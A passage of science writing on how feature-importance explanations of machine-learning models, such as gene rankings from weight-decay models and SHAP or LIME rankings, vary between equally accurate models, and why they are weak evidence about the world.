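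Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each tried ten strengths of weight decay on ten splits, averaged the explanations and reported the top 50 genes. The 12 genes most characteristic of weak weight decay appeared in none of the reports when the strengths centred on strong weight decay, but each appeared in roughly 40% to 100% of the reports when the strengths centred on weak weight decay. The average accuracy of the two sets of models differed by 0.06 percentage points. After Bensmail removed 25 genes that both kinds of model ranked highly, two shortlists of ten genes for further study shared only 2.4 genes on average.

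Logistic regression with weight decay gives the same map for every seed. A researcher who only retrained with new seeds would therefore find the map stable, but would not learn that it depended on the strength of weight decay.

HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports when the range of weight decay strengths was more conventional. Yet independent laboratory studies have found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue. A gene's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Bensmail doesn't claim that models with strong weight decay are biologically more correct.

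In a second experiment, Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting whether tumours resist radiation and fitted it to 20 resamples of the patients. Two fits shared only about 9 of their top 50 genes. When Bensmail compared their explanations for the same 40 patients, they still shared only about 10. One fit's explanations for two separate groups of 40 patients shared about 47. The disagreement therefore came from the models rather than from which patients were explained. But the models were not equally good. Their scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

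Business researchers also commonly treat explanations as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% did this. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

To test how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues generated 81 data sets from known formulas, varying the number of features, their correlation and the complexity of the formula. SHAP and LIME usually recovered the direction and relative importance of the features well, but they did much worse on some data sets, even when the models were accurate. The researchers also compared the ten best models for each data set, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. A feature's rank typically varied between these models by about 10% of the number of features. In one data set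 with 20 features, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

The more the ten models' SHAP feature rankings agreed, the closer they tended to be to the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 across the data sets. Agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with how close the rankings were to the true one. A researcher with one map can therefore get a useful sign of whether its ranking is right by training several more models and checking whether their rankings match.

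This check works less well for the direction of an effect, where the correlation with SHAP agreement was only 0.33. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing them with experiments or methods designed to identify causes. In one study they cite, researchers used SHAP to find features that might help restaurants survive, then estimated their effects with a separate causal method.
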